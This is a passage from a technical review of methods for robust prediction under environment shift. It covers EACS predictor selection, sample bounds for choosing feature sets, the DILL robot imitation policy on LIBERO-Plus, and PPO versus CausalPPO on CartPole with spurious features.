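2. In each training environment, measure every predictor's error and summarize the features, for example by their variances and correlations.
3. Learn a rule that uses the summary to choose a predictor, so as to minimize the average error over the training environments.
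4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled observations and apply the rule.

The rule can learn when to drop a feature only if that feature became unreliable in some training environments. EACS also needs a batch of observations before its first prediction.

Zuo and Wang tested EACS on 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each of 730 days as an environment and predicting rentals from four weather variables. Least squares on all four variables had a mean squared error of 35.08, compared with 33.78 for EACS. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) selected no variables in any of the five rounds of testing, so it could predict only the average, and its error was 47.44. A contextual predictor, which adjusts all its weights to the day's summary instead of choosing among fixed predictors, had the lowest error, 30.37.

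That flexibility can cause large errors in unfamiliar environments. In a test predicting log income from census records, with states as environments, the methods differed by less than 1% when they learned their own summaries. With a fixed summary, the contextual predictor's error in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for least squares. Alaska's summary lay far outside the training range, and the contextual predictor extrapolated its weights.

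Neither adaptive method can distinguish environments that give the observations the same distribution. In the example above, the observed variables have the same distribution whether noise of variance 8 is added to X or to the hidden C₁. The pooled predictor's error variance is 3.5 in both cases. Without X, the error variance is 2 if the noise was added to X, but 10 if it was added to C₁. The agent should therefore drop X in the first case and keep it in the second, but it cannot determine which case it is in from unlabelled observations. The reversed gauge poses the same problem, because with Gaussian noise, readings at gain −1 have the same distribution as readings at gain 1.

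A few labelled examples from the new environment can settle the question. Kostin and colleagues study a learner that has plenty of training data, a list of candidate feature sets and a small labelled sample from the new environment. If the best candidate's expected squared error is lower than the others' by at least Δ, the number of labelled examples needed to exploit this grows in proportion to

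log(number of candidates) / Δ.

They prove that no algorithm can reliably do better. In the gauge example, the two candidates differ by 1.22 at gain −1 and by 0.18 at gain 0, so an agent would need about seven times as many examples to recognize a disconnected gauge as a reversed one. This requires a careful procedure, because with simple cross-validation the number of examples may grow with 1/Δ², which would make the ratio about 44. The result also requires that the feature distribution not change too much. When the candidates are too close to tell apart, choosing the wrong one does little harm.

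### Robots that learn from demonstrations

For agents, the most informative comparisons keep the data and the network fixed and change only the objective. Kim and colleagues made such a comparison with vision-language-action models, large networks that take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. These models imitate demonstrations and receive no reward. The researchers' method, DILL, has two stages:

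1. Train two encoders on video clips that have been altered in viewpoint, background, lighting or image quality. The task encoder learns to give similar codes to the same clip under different alterations, and the domain encoder to different clips under the same alteration. A further term discourages overlap between the two kinds of code.
2. Train the policy to imitate the demonstrations while also predicting the task code of the next few frames. The same kind of term keeps the policy's code for the current image separate from the domain code.

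The task encoder compares altered versions of the same clip, so it doesn't depend on environments containing the same mixture of states. This avoids the main danger of MISA's code matching in the first stage, but the designer has to know which alterations shouldn't matter.

The main test used LIBERO-Plus, which alters a set of simulated manipulation tasks called LIBERO. Kim and colleagues trained a control policy with the same network and the same altered clips, but only to imitate. They also compared DILL with OpenVLA-OFT, the strongest of five existing models in the test. Success rates, in percent, were:

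| Change | Control | DILL | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 81.6 | 95.3 |
| Camera | 39.3 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Lighting | 56.8 | 69.4 | 76.8 |
| Background | 50.5 | 70.0 | 93.6 |
| Image noise | 6.3 | 68.7 | 49.9 |
| Average of the four changes | 38.2 | 69.1 | 57.7 |

The control matched DILL on the original tasks but did much worse on every kind of visual change, so exposure to altered images does not explain DILL's advantage. However, DILL falls behind OpenVLA-OFT when the average also includes changes to the instructions, the robot's starting position and the layout of objects, succeeding 50.8% of the time compared with 55.8%. With changed instructions, DILL succeeds 2.9% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 70.5%. The researchers report no result for the control on these other changes, so it is unclear whether the invariance objective contributed to DILL's failure with changed instructions.

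The control did no better when the researchers deliberately created a shortcut in the swapped-camera experiment described at the start. It succeeded on 82% of trials with the training views but only 2% with the views swapped. DILL succeeded on 66% and 58%, respectively, so it would do better overall if more than about 22% of trials had swapped views.

Separating task from appearance in the video codes, rather than predicting future frames, removed the shortcut. A version that predicted ordinary video codes, which mix the two, never succeeded with swapped views. A version that kept the separated codes but made no predictions succeeded 62% of the time with swapped views, although its success with the training views fell to 50%.

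On a real robot arm, Kim and colleagues trained policies to point at or place objects of a given colour, with each colour always seen from the same side. When they swapped the sides, DILL followed the instruction in 80.2% of trials and a plain imitation policy in 29.7%. All these results come from the method's own developers, and most of the visual changes are of the same kinds as the alterations used to train the encoders. But on the real robot, DILL also succeeded more often with shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter, which were not among those alterations (82.0% of trials compared with 64.0%).

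### Agents that learn from reward

There is less evidence from reinforcement learning. The experiments with MISA and invariant policy optimization (IPO) also came from the methods' developers, and used a few simulated tasks. None of the comparisons described here tests a MISA-type encoder against pooled training on a large set of image-based tasks.

The CartPole experiment of da Costa Cunha and colleagues shows how much is at stake. They added eight spurious features to the four physical variables. In training, these features encoded the best action, and in the test they were pure noise. An ordinary PPO agent received all twelve variables, while CausalPPO received only the four physical ones. Average returns were:

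| Version of the task | PPO, training | PPO, test | CausalPPO, training | CausalPPO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pole | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Long pole | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavy pole | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

PPO lost at least 95% of its return when the shortcut stopped working. With the standard and long poles, CausalPPO, which ignores the shortcut, did better than PPO even in training. With the heavy pole, its return was 144 points lower than PPO's in training but 333 points higher in the test.

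The experiment doesn't test an invariance method, because the researchers chose CausalPPO's inputs for it. Their tasks could be used for such a test, since the training data come from four environments. Both learners would have to receive all twelve variables from the same four environments and differ only in their objective.

In the same study's image-based transfer experiment, an agent learned to drive a simulated car and then faced heavy visual distractions. Adapting mainly the encoder to the new images raised the agent's average return from −43.0 to −13.1. Adaptation therefore helped, but to test whether invariance helped, the study would also need to apply the same adaptation to an agent with ordinary training and compare the returns.
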